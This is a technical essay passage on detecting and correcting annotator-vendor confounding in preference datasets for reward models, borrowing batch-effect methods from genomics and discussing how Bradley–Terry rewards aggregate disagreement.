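Overlap as defined above is either present or absent. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, propose a measure of degree, which they call connectivity. Consider two candidate reward functions, *f* and *g*, and write Δ for the difference between a function's scores for the two responses in a pair. Then

connectivity = smallest value, over all *f* and *g*, of E[ (Δ*f* − Δ*g*)² ] / Var( *f* − *g* )

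The numerator measures how much the two functions differ on the training pairs. The denominator measures how much they differ on the responses that matter in use, with the variance taken within each prompt. If some *f* and *g* agree on every training pair but differ in use, the connectivity is zero, and the data give no basis for choosing between them.

In the simplest case, each response to a single prompt has its own score. Connectivity then corresponds to the Fiedler value, a standard measure of how well a network holds together. In this network, a line joins any two responses that annotators have compared. Suppose there are four responses, with a fixed number of comparisons divided equally among the lines. If annotators compare only A with B and C with D, the value is 0, and nobody can tell whether A is better than C. If they also compare B with C, the responses form a chain and the value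 is 0.20. Adding a comparison of A with D closes the chain into a ring and raises the value to 0.50. Comparing all six pairs raises it to 0.67.

Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in the learned score differences, proportional to 1/connectivity times a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows. In their simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the margin, which is the size of the true score differences, because a small error can reverse a close ranking.

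They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts, using another reward model's choices as the correct labels.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

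The two datasets that emphasise safety have low connectivity to general prompts and the lowest accuracy, but the one with about a quarter of the other's connectivity is slightly more accurate. The four datasets also differ in annotators, prompts and responses, so comparing them can't establish how much connectivity contributed.

A developer can make up for missing comparisons by assuming more about the scores. *DIAL* (2026), a method for calibrating automated judges against people, assumes that human scores lie in a learned space with *d* directions. To the extent that this holds, the human comparisons only have to distinguish those *d* directions, and the network of compared items doesn't have to be connected.

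High connectivity does not protect against source confounding. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training converges to the closest fit to the preferences in the data, and those preferences include the vendor's contribution. Connectivity can reveal the confounding if the candidate functions include a vendor term. In the two-vendor example, it is then exactly zero.

### Designing the collection

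The surest remedy is to assign pairs to vendors at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation across a representative population the gold standard. When people write their own prompts, a buyer can keep the writers' labels and also have other people label the same answers for a random share of the prompts. Comparing the two sets of labels would show how much the writers' preferences differ from other people's.

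*Experimental design for single-cell RNA sequencing* adds replication and blocking, two principles that R. A. Fisher set out alongside randomisation in 1935. Here, replication means having several annotators per pair, and blocking means dividing each kind of item evenly among the batches. Blocking matters most for rare topics. If a collection has ten prompts about kidney transplants and a coin toss assigns each one to one of two vendors, there is an 11% chance that one vendor will get at least eight of them. Grouping the prompts by topic and randomly assigning half of each group to each vendor prevents this.

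Full randomisation is impossible if some vendors lack the necessary skills. Song, Chan and Wei proved that less demanding designs are enough for their model of single-cell data. In a reference-panel design, one batch contains every cell type and each other batch contains at least two. In a chain-type design, each batch shares two cell types with the next. More generally, given some mild conditions on the genes, the model can separate batch effects from cell types if any two batches are linked by a series of batches in which each shares at least two types with the next.

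In preference data, the shared material is a set of bridge items, which are identical pairs labeled by two or more vendors. One kind of bridge item is enough if vendors differ by a constant in log-odds, as the extra row in the matrix showed. Two kinds are needed if a vendor differs from the reference vendor in both consistency and criterion. Pairs with equally detailed answers show the difference in consistency. Once that is known, pairs with unequally detailed answers show the extra weight the vendor puts on detail.

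Comparing vendors through a chain is cheaper than using a full panel but less precise. If each link between neighbouring vendors has a standard error of 0.10, a comparison across three links has a standard error of 0.17.

Psychologists and educational testers have long linked groups of raters in a similar way. *Rating the Raters* (2026) does so for language models that rate hate speech. It holds the comments' scores and the survey questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human raters, then estimates the remaining parameters from the models' ratings, which puts the human and model raters on one scale.

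The buyer also has to keep a pseudonymous identifier for each annotator, the date, and the version of the instructions, all of which are permanently lost when labels are merged. Without identifiers, nobody could check whether an apparent difference between vendors came from two or three prolific people.

### Reference samples and the ratio method

Genomics has a method for completely confounded batches, if the laboratories plan for it. Each laboratory processes a sample of the same reference material alongside its own samples, then divides every measurement by the reference's value for the same gene. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why this works in *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method*. They assume that within a batch, the instrument's reading is proportional to the true concentration. The constant of proportionality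 changes from batch to batch, but dividing by the reference's value cancels it.

Suppose a gene's true concentration is 6 in patients and 3 in both healthy people and the reference. The laboratory testing the patients has instruments that double every reading, so it records 12 for patients and 6 for the reference. The laboratory testing the healthy people has instruments that halve every reading, so it records 1.5 for both healthy people and the reference. The raw readings for patients and healthy people differ eightfold, but their ratios to the reference are 2 and 1, which gives the correct twofold difference.

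The test used material from the Quartet project, which grew cell lines from identical twin sisters and their parents. Laboratories measured RNA, proteins and metabolites from all four people. Yu and colleagues made one twin the reference and treated the other three people as the groups to compare. For each type of measurement, they selected data from 15 batches. In the balanced version, every batch contributed one sample from each of the four people. In the confounded version, each batch contained samples from the reference and only one of the other three people, with five batches for each of the three.

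When the researchers combined all three types of measurement, ComBat and simple centring, which subtracts each batch's average, sorted the balanced samples perfectly by person. On the confounded data, both performed at roughly chance level. The ratio method worked well on both the balanced and the confounded data and ranked first of seven methods overall. Even one reference sample per batch helped, and Yu and colleagues recommend two or three. Including three in a run of 96 samples adds about 3.2% to the cost.

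This was a favourable test because the reference was the identical twin of one of the people studied, and all the samples came from the same kind of cell. Yu and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation in which every method, including the ratio method, performed worse under strong confounding.

Walker, Liao and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical Bayes accomodation of batch-effects in microarray data*, compared samples from patients with muscular dystrophy, processed at one university, with samples from healthy controls, processed at another. Both sites included identical pooled RNA in every batch as a reference sample. Before correction, 85 genes appeared to differ between the two sites' reference samples, and after correction none did. The result after correction is a weak test of the method, because the correction relies on those same samples, but the 85 genes are direct evidence of a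 site effect.

Preference labels are partly protected from vendor differences because a vendor's general generosity applies to both responses and cancels in the comparison. Correcting for differences in how consistently vendors label and which criteria they use requires bridge items, which are pairs that both vendors label. The difference between the two vendors' log-odds on these pairs is an estimate of the vendor effect, which a developer can subtract from the log-odds on other pairs.

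Several of the ratio method's limits carry over:

- The method can't correct a gene that is missing from the reference, such as a male-specific gene when the reference comes from a woman. Likewise, bridge items without code can't show how vendors differ on code.
- The method assumes that the batch affects the reference and the study samples alike. If Translated's annotators had labelled English bridge items, a correction for Chinese prompts would assume that they judge both languages in the same way.
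- Laboratories have to include the reference from the start. Buyers can sometimes send old pairs to a second vendor, but the original annotators may have left or received new training.

Two further problems arise only with human annotators. Annotators may recognise a bridge item they have seen before and repeat their earlier answer. Shared items can also show that two vendors disagree without showing which of them the reward model should follow.

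*Quartet RNA reference materials improve the quality of transcriptomic data* advises laboratories to run the reference material before they start on valuable samples, and then to include it routinely. It recommends at least three reference groups, with two replicates of each, for checking a laboratory's proficiency. A buyer could similarly use several kinds of bridge item in the calibration weeks and a few in every later delivery.

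### How many bridge items are enough

Two or three reference samples are enough in genomics because each provides thousands of fairly precise measurements. A preference pair provides only one choice, so a buyer needs many more bridge items.

Suppose each of two vendors supplies one label for every bridge item, and the buyer wants to know whether one vendor's annotators choose the more detailed answer more often. The suitable test is McNemar's, which looks only at the items where the two labels differ. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi, uses the corresponding formula for sample size:

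*n* = [ 1.96 · √*D* + 0.84 · √(*D* − *δ*²) ]² / *δ*²

Here *D* is the share of items on which the two labels differ, and *δ* is the difference between the vendors' rates of choosing the detailed answer. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

A reasonable value for *D* is 0.4. Two people from the same pool would disagree that often on pairs where 72% of the pool prefers one answer. The number of bridge items is then:

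| Difference between vendors (*δ*) | Bridge items if *D* = 0.3 | Bridge items if *D* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 233 | 312 |
| 5 percentage points | 939 | 1,253 |
| 2 percentage points | 5,878 | 7,838 |

With 1,253 items and *D* = 0.4, the labels would differ on about 500. With a five-point difference, one vendor would choose the detailed answer on about 282 of these and the other on about 219. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the ordinary version of the test needs fewer pairs than the exact conditional version or the version with a continuity correction, so the choice of test slightly affects the labeling cost.

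In the two-vendor example, the vendors differed by 25 points on medical prompts, and fewer than 60 items would be enough to detect that difference. Sending 1,253 items to a second vendor would cover about 3% of the pairs in a collection as large as HelpSteer3-Preference, which is close to the proportion of reference samples in a sequencing run.

A single overall test can miss differences between vendors that cancel out across topics. For example, one vendor might favour detail more than the other in medical answers and less in casual ones. Detecting a five-point change in the vendor gap from one topic to another takes about 2,500 bridge items per topic, which in total is four times as many as the overall test needs.

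The formula also treats the items as independent, which they are not if the same people label many of them. If each annotator labels 25 bridge items and the correlation between results from the same annotator is 0.05, the number of items required rises by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, from about 1,250 to 2,750. The buyer can estimate that correlation only if the labels still include annotator identifiers.

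## How to detect a source effect

Most preference datasets contain no bridge items, so a team usually has to look for source effects using whatever provenance information the records include. Genomics laboratories routinely run checks of this kind, and most of these checks can be applied to preference pairs. It makes sense to start with the checks that need only a table of records and leave those that require training new reward models until last.

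### Counting what each source labelled

A cross-table of sources against prompt types and generators shows where the sources don't overlap. It is adapted from the "confounding plot" in genomics, which shows how strongly technical variables are associated with biological ones. Saarimäki, Federico and colleagues (2021) used such plots in *Manually curated transcriptomics data collection for toxicogenomic assessment of engineered nanomaterials* while preparing 101 datasets on how nanomaterials affect gene activity. When they found technical variation, they checked whether it was associated with a variable of interest, and they corrected only the batches that had no such association.

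They also rejected datasets with design flaws that no correction could fix. Often a laboratory had used one dye for one experimental group and a different dye for the other, so the effect of the dye could not be separated from the effect of the group. A preference dataset has the same flaw if the interface always shows the newer model's answer second.

Tabulating only two variables at a time can miss confounding. Suppose a buyer divides the work like this:

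| | Pairs from newer models | Pairs from older models |
|---|---|---|
| Medical prompts | Vendor A | Vendor B |
| Casual prompts | Vendor B | Vendor A |

A source effect can be hidden when each vendor labels only some combinations of topic and generator. For example, vendor A might label medical answers from newer models and casual answers from older ones, in equal numbers, while vendor B labels the other two combinations. A table of vendor against topic is then balanced, and so is a table of vendor against generator. But if vendor A's annotators like detail, it will look as though people in general want more detail in medical answers from newer models and in casual answers from older ones. Only a table of all three variables shows the problem, because it has empty cells for the combinations each vendor never labeled.

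Even a complete table describes only what each vendor received. It contains no information about whether the vendors judge differently.

### Principal components

Sources can also differ in ways that no recorded category captures. An embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, gives a finer picture. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Plotting the pairs along the first two directions, with a colour for each source, shows whether the sources form separate clusters. Principal component regression reduces the plot to one number:

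share due to source = Σ λₖ · R²ₖ / Σ λₖ

Here λₖ is the variance along component *k*, and R²ₖ is the fraction of that variance that the source explains. *Data normalization for addressing the challenges in the analysis* describes a stricter version for gene data that counts only the components significantly related to the batch.

For preference pairs, R² depends on how the team computes the difference between the two responses' embeddings. If it subtracts the embedding of Response 2 from that of Response 1 and the order is random, the differences average roughly zero in every source, so R² is close to zero however much the sources differ. Subtracting the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's keeps the direction of the preference.

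In the original two-vendor example, each pair scores +1 if the annotator chose the more detailed answer and −1 otherwise. Vendor A's average on medical prompts is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and vendor B's on casual prompts is 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30. Vendor explains about 21% of the variance in these scores, but topic explains the same share because each vendor handled only one topic.

The source of a sample can explain more of the variation in a dataset than the condition being studied. *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* (Liefaard, Moore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether breast cancer could be detected from RNA in blood platelets, using samples from six hospitals. On a two-dimensional map, the samples grouped by hospital but not by diagnosis. On average, the hospital explained 19% of the variation in a gene's activity, and cancer explained 14%. Hospital and diagnosis were also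 strongly associated, since most of the healthy women's samples came from one hospital in Amsterdam and most of the patients' samples came from two others.

A source effect can be harmful even when the vendor explains only a small share of the variance. If a vendor affects only a direction with 2% of the variance, its share cannot exceed 2%. The reward may still depend heavily on that direction, for example if it represents length.

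### Local mixing

Two sources can overlap on the main components and still separate on narrow subjects such as tax law. Single-cell biologists look for this kind of local separation between batches by checking which batches each cell's nearest neighbours come from. The *k*-nearest-neighbour batch-effect test (kBET) uses a chi-squared test to compare the mix of batches in a neighbourhood with the mix in the whole dataset. *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* explains that kBET tests the neighbourhoods of a random 10% of the data points and reports the fraction that fail.

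In preference data, a pair's neighbours are the pairs with similar prompts and responses. Suppose two vendors each labelled half of a dataset. If a neighbourhood of 50 pairs splits 30 to 20 between the vendors, it does not differ significantly from the dataset's even split at the usual 5% level (χ² = 2), but a 35 to 15 split does (χ² = 8).

The local inverse Simpson's index (LISI) instead estimates the effective number of sources in a neighbourhood:

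LISI = 1 / Σ *p*ₛ²

where *p*ₛ is the share of neighbours from source *s*, usually with more weight on the closest ones. An even mix of two vendors gives 2, a 90–10 mix gives 1.22, and a single vendor gives 1.

kBET and LISI are better at detecting a difference than at measuring its size. *CellMixS* (Lütge, Zyprych-Walczak and colleagues, 2021) compared eight such metrics on real datasets. kBET scores tracked the strength of the batch effect poorly, and most metrics that score each cell's neighbourhood, including LISI, levelled off once the batches were clearly separated.

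Maximising LISI can also favour data from which real biological differences have been removed. Andreatta, Hérault and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-supervised integration of single-cell transcriptomics data*, simulated three batches, one with two cell types in equal parts and the others with one type each. With no batch effect, LISI was about 1.75, well below the maximum of 3, because cells of one type had neighbours from only two batches. When they also removed the difference between the cell types, LISI rose to about 2.75.

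Their remedy is to calculate LISI separately for each cell type. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* does the same with kBET. The equivalent for preference data is to measure how well sources mix within each prompt type. This is impossible under complete confounding, because each prompt type then has pairs from only one source.

### Predicting the source from the text

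A classifier that predicts the source from the prompt and both responses can combine weak clues that wouldn't show up in a plot. Genomics researchers predict a sample's batch from its gene activity for the same purpose. If the classifier is clearly more accurate on held-out pairs than always guessing the most common source, the comparisons shown to annotators differ by source.

A classifier's ability to identify a pair's source doesn't prove that the source biases the reward. The classifier could recognise Translated's pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference by their language, even if Translated's annotators judged exactly as Scale AI's would have. Source confounding also requires the source to affect the preference labels, and the classifier is trained without them. Where the annotators do judge differently, one group may just rate all responses more generously, which cancels within each pair.

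Simulations by Soneson and colleagues show that a real batch effect does not always influence a prediction model. When batch was unrelated to the groups the model had to distinguish, and no gene truly differed between the groups, the gene-selection methods selected almost none of the genes that batch affected. They selected more of these genes as the confounding between batch and group increased.

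Low accuracy can be misleading too. Suppose 5% of a dataset's prompts are about grief and all of them go to vendor A, while the other 95% are divided at random and equally between A and B. Vendor A then labels 52.5% of the pairs. Even the best possible classifier could identify the vendor from the prompt only 52.5% of the time, the same as always guessing A. Yet the labels for grief are completely confounded with the vendor, which breaking the results down by topic would reveal.

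### Predicting the label from provenance alone

A provenance-only baseline predicts the label from the source alone, without the text. In the platelet study, Liefaard and colleagues trained a classifier on samples from a single hospital and tested it on 249 samples from two others. Of the 100 cancer samples, 94 came from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and all 149 healthy samples came from the other hospital. A rule that labeled every Massachusetts General sample as cancer and every other sample as healthy would have been right for 243 of the 249 (98%) without any blood test, while the trained classifier was right for 41%.

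A vendor's name alone cannot predict which response in a pair is preferred, because it applies to both. The baseline needs facts that differ between the two responses, such as their generators or their positions on the screen. A team can start with position alone, then add the generator, then fit a separate ranking of generators for each vendor. If the last step improves predictions on held-out pairs, the vendors either disagree about the generators or received different prompts.

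A high score is ambiguous, as it was for the video generators in IsoVRBench, because some generators produce better work. A low score doesn't rule out a source effect. If the same model wrote both responses, the generator can't predict which one is preferred, but the vendors may still disagree about detail.

Scoring the reward model separately on the pairs the baseline gets wrong is more informative. Suppose the baseline is right on 75% of pairs and the reward model on 80%. If the reward model is right on 95% of the pairs the baseline gets right and 35% of the others, it mostly repeats the ranking of generators. Some gap is normal, because the pairs the baseline gets wrong include careless labels that no model should predict.

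### Testing for interactions

The next check asks whether sources reward different features. Lütge and colleagues used a comparable model for gene activity:

activity = baseline + cell type + batch + (cell type × batch) + error

The term in brackets is an interaction, which allows the batch to affect some cell types more than others. Nearly all of the most variable genes had this interaction in one of their datasets, but only a minority did in another.

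In a preference model, the plain batch term cancels, and the interactions remain:

log-odds of preferring A to B = Σ ( *β*ⱼ + *w*ₛⱼ ) · Δⱼ

Here Δⱼ is the difference between the two responses in feature *j*, such as length. All sources give the feature weight *β*ⱼ, and source *s* gives it an extra weight *w*ₛⱼ. The team fits the model with and without the *w* terms and tests whether including them improves the fit. If two vendors labelled similar but not identical pairs, detecting a five-percentage-point difference in how often they choose the longer answer takes about 1,570 pairs from each.

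Testing many features produces false alarms. With 32 features and five vendors, comparing four vendors with the fifth on each feature takes 128 tests, and about six would pass the 5% threshold by chance.

Topics can also produce an apparent source effect. In the two-vendor example, the test would attribute the whole gap of 2.0 to the vendors. Adding a topic × detail term would prevent this only if both vendors had labelled both topics. A difference in consistency also produces interactions, but it changes every weight in about the same ratio, as with MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers.

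### How a random split hides the problem

Developers usually test a reward model on a random sample of the pairs they collected. If the dataset pools several sources, each source contributes to both the training and test pairs, so a model that has learned a source's habits scores higher on the test.

In the two-vendor example, the reward model learns to prefer the detailed answer for medical prompts and the shorter one for casual prompts. On a random split it is right for 80% of the medical pairs and 65% of the casual ones, or 72.5% overall. If the vendors swapped topics, the same model would be right for 55% and 35%, or 45% overall, which is worse than guessing.

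Soneson and colleagues measured this kind of error in simulated gene data, where they could control the true difference between groups. They used measurements from a cancer trial to simulate two groups of equal size, such as treated and untreated patients, processed in two batches. They set the confounding at four levels, ranging from both groups spread evenly over the batches to each batch containing only one group. For each setting, they simulated ten datasets and trained four types of classifier to tell the groups apart, with two ways of choosing genes.

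They then estimated each classifier's error with cross-validation and with an external test on separate data that had no batch effect. Cross-validation divides the training data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. In the first simulations, no gene truly differed between the groups, so the correct error rate was 50%.

| Confounding | Error on external data | Cross-validated error | Cross-validated error after ComBat |
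|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 50% | About 50% | No bias to remove |
| Intermediate | About 50% | Too low | Still too low |
| Strong | About 50% | Lower still | Still too low |
| Full | About 50% | 0% | Often far too high |

With full confounding, cross-validation indicated that the classifiers made no mistakes at all, when they were no better than a coin toss.

ComBat failed for different reasons at different levels of confounding. At the intermediate and strong levels, the researchers set it to preserve any difference associated with the groups. Part of the batch effect was associated with the groups, so ComBat preserved that part too, and the classifiers continued to use it.

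Under full confounding, batch and group were the same variable, and ComBat could only make the two batches' averages equal. As a result, the training and test parts of a group deviate from the group's average in opposite directions. Suppose a gene's corrected average in one group is zero over five equal parts of the data. If the four training parts average +0.1, the test part must average −0.4. The classifier learns that the gene is high in this group, but it is low in the test samples, so the classifier makes more mistakes than random guessing would.

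The results were better when some genes truly differed. Cross-validation then had no visible bias when confounding was absent or intermediate, and ComBat made the classifiers more accurate. With strong confounding the estimates were still badly biased, and with full confounding ComBat again overcorrected. *Empirical evaluation of data normalization methods for molecular classification* similarly concludes that normalising confounded data may improve a classifier but does not correct the bias in its cross-validated accuracy.

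### Holding out a source

A held-out-source test trains the reward model on all sources but one and tests it on the source left out. It is modeled on a practice in genomics, validation on samples from another study, which can expose errors that random splits miss. Liefaard and colleagues first tested two classifiers on a random 29% of their samples, which they had set aside. Both had an AUC of 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen patient scored higher than a randomly chosen healthy woman 85% of the time. On 73 new samples, the AUCs were 0.55 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

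One of the original six hospitals collected the new samples later, using the same protocol. A classifier trained on that hospital's earlier samples alone reached only 0.62 on the new ones. The hospital's name therefore did not fully describe the source. A team with preference data should hold out recruitment waves and delivery periods as well as vendors.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on reward models. It studies weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. For comparison, Le, Cao and colleagues also trained the stronger model directly on each dataset's own labels. The table shows the percentage of pairs that these directly trained models, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, predicted correctly.

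| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 is 18.4 points less accurate on Anthropic's pairs than on HelpSteer3's. A model trained on Anthropic's pairs is 72.6% accurate on them, which is 6.7 points below the HelpSteer3 model's accuracy on HelpSteer3, so 6.7 points of the drop probably reflect a harder test. The remaining 11.7 points come from training on HelpSteer3 instead of Anthropic's pairs. Some of that difference may be due to the amount of data, since Anthropic's training set is more than six times as large.

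It is important to compare models on the same test set because the raw change in accuracy from one test set to another can have the wrong sign. A model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs scored 72.5% on similar pairs and 92.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, where a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3%. Averaged over all the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets tested and two model families, training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by 5.2 points.

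A random split can also lead a developer to choose the wrong method. Le and colleagues used HelpSteer3 to compare three existing methods of weak-to-strong training. The methods scored 75.7%, 71.9% and 58.4% on HelpSteer3's own test pairs, but their order reversed on Anthropic's pairs, where they scored 54.4%, 61.0% and 62.9%. The team's own method, which discourages the model's internal representations from drifting during training, did relatively well on both, scoring 77.6% and 61.2%.

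### New content or a new source

The content changes along with the source, so none of these drops measures a source effect in the labels. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic Helpful. A reward model trained on long answers may be bad at judging short ones, whoever labelled them. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, not people. Le and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate these causes. Hornung, Causeur and Bernau describe the same ambiguity in biology, where new datasets differ in both how laboratories took measurements and which people they studied.

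Separating the two requires changing one at a time. Suppose a team trains a reward model on vendor A's labels for general prompts, then has both vendors label the same held-out general and coding pairs. The accuracies might be:

| | General prompts | Coding prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A's labels | 76% | 68% |
| Vendor B's labels | 73% | 65% |

An ordinary test on another dataset would show a drop of 11 points, from 76% to 65%. New content accounts for 8 of those points, as the comparison along a row shows, since the vendor stays the same. The remaining 3 points must come from the labels, because the pairs stay the same down a column.

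That 3-point drop could still mean only that vendor B's annotators are less consistent, which would lower any model's accuracy. To check, the team can train a second model on vendor B's labels for the same training pairs. Suppose it scores 75% on A's labels for the general test pairs and 74% on B's. The first model scores 3 points lower on B's labels than on A's, and the second scores 1 point lower. On average, B's labels are therefore 2 points harder to predict, and each model has a 1-point advantage on its own vendor's labels. This advantage is the evidence that the models learned their vendors' habits.

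Effects this small take many bridge items to confirm: if the two vendors' labels differ on 40% of pairs, detecting even a one-point gap in a single model's accuracy takes about 31,000, by the formula given earlier. A team without bridge items can compare pairs matched on prompt type, generators and length, but any content difference that the matching misses will still look like a source effect.

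## Which source differences are errors

Bridge items can show that two sources judge the same pairs differently, but not which source is wrong, or whether either is. Genomics researchers can usually skip this question because the scanner's effect on a measurement is irrelevant to the disease they are studying. But in preference data, one pool may differ from another because its members misread the instructions or because they want something different.

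*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement by its cause. Lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and administrative mistakes produce noise, which a team can fix by improving the task. Disagreement is signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. This suggests testing whether clearer instructions would remove a difference. The test works for a misread rule, but strict enough instructions would remove any difference. If a buyer tells annotators in two countries to prefer whichever answer favours lower taxes, the two groups will agree, but this would not mean that either had been mistaken before.

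Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a finer division, borrowed from survey research. They write the error in a label as

error = *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ

where *β*ⱼ is the difficulty of item *j*, *ρ*ᵢ is annotator *i*'s stable tendency, and *σ*ᵢⱼₜ covers passing conditions on occasion *t*, such as fatigue. Suppose two people twice judge the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. The one with medical knowledge answers "true" both times and the other answers "false" both times, which is a difference in *ρ*. Someone who gets an easy astronomy question right once and wrong once shows *σ*. Separating the two requires the same person to label the same item more than once. In a second version of the framework, each annotator has a true answer of their own, and a stable difference between people may then be no error at all.

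### The argument for removing the difference

A team is right to remove a source difference if there is one target preference, the source is irrelevant to that preference, and the team can estimate the difference, but any of these conditions can be false.

A single target is plausible when a question has a correct answer. It is doubtful for much of preference data, since most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined came from taste or ambiguous prompts. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) attributes less than 25% of the disagreements between individuals in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to pure annotation error. Such disagreements may average out when whole pools are compared. A buyer can also turn a matter of taste into an error by writing a rule about it. For example, annotators who followed a personal preference for length broke HelpSteer2-Preference's tie-breaker rule.

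The second premise is hard to judge for a whole source, because a vendor label combines the effects of its annotators, their training, the guidelines, the interface and the working hours. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors. Correcting for vendor removes the effect of an interface that always shows the newer model's answer second, which has no bearing on what users want, but it also removes the effect of medical training, which may be highly relevant. The paper also separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic kind. But this distinction doesn't identify errors, since a misread instruction can affect judgments as systematically as a religious conviction.

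Estimating a source difference requires overlap between sources, but even perfect overlap leaves a problem that does not arise in genomics. Genomics researchers want the contrast between patients and healthy people, which stays the same if they subtract a constant from both. A reward model has to learn the preference itself, which would change. In the two-vendor example, the crossed design gave a topic gap of 0.8 whichever vendor was the reference, but it did not establish how much people like detail in casual answers. The log-odds are 0.6 in vendor A's labels and −0.6 in vendor B's, and the true value is zero only if it lies exactly halfway between them. The example assumed that it does, but real labels cannot establish this. Removing a source difference therefore means moving the labels towards a chosen reference, and that choice determines whose preference counts.

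### What a single reward does with disagreement

A team that corrects nothing still combines its sources by some rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that the reward model does not receive, such as the annotator's identity, the objective of the task, the day of the week or a momentary error. The paper shows that when annotators with different hidden contexts label the same responses, a single Bradley–Terry reward ranks those responses by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives.

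The reason lies in the point where training stops. At the best fit, the win probabilities that the model predicts for a response add up to the actual ones:

Σ σ( *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) ) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*)

Both sums run over all responses *b*, *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of people who prefer *a* to *b*, and a response ties with itself. The left side is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with a larger total of actual wins must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. The identity holds exactly only when labels are unlimited and the model can give each response any score.

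*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the Borda winner is not the majority's choice. Five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The last column below adds the scores that a Bradley–Terry model would learn from equal numbers of each comparison, with blue set to zero.

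| | Prefer it to red | Prefer it to blue | Prefer it to green | Average | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 40% | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Blue | 60% | – | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Green | 0% | 40% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Most people prefer blue to red, and most prefer blue to green, but the fitted model gives red the highest score because everyone prefers red to green. The model predicts that 58% of people would choose red over blue, when only 40% do.

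Without green, blue would beat red by 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda count relative to the mix of responses that the pairs are drawn from, and in this example red outranks blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of that mix. Two prompt collections could therefore produce rewards that rank red and blue in opposite orders, even with the same annotators making the same judgements. This source effect would arise because one collection's generator wrote the "green" answer more often.

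The way a vendor delivers labels also matters. Halpern and colleagues explain that many developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before training, which replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule. The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, so blue would come first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. This may be less of a conflict than it seems, because when a pair has only one label, that label is also its majority.

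A Borda winner is not necessarily a mistake. The Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, though critics say it rewards blandness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prefer to follow majorities. They propose a rule that picks the response a majority prefers to each of the others, if there is one, and otherwise chooses at random among the strongest contenders.

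Comparisons also leave out how much a preference matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant reduces the benefit by 1 unit for 80% of students and increases it by 10 for the other 20%. Mentioning it then adds 1.2 units on average, but 80% of students prefer the answer that omits it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The ranking from comparisons does match the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response.

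Under the Borda count, annotators can also gain by misreporting. If the three people who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, blue would win with 6 pairwise votes to green's 5 and red's 4. A pool of annotators with a shared aim could do this, and its labels would no longer match its members' preferences.

### Four answers and their best cases

The best reason to remove a difference between sources is that users never interact with the vendor that introduced it. If one vendor trained its annotators to use "much better" freely, that habit doesn't reflect what anyone wants from the answers. Removing the difference also leaves the team with a single reward, which is easier to test than several.

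A developer who keeps a separate estimate for each group can still average them later, but once a team has adjusted the labels to a common level, nobody can recover the differences between groups from those labels. This matters most when a minority has strong reasons for its preference, like the low-income students in the Pell Grant example.

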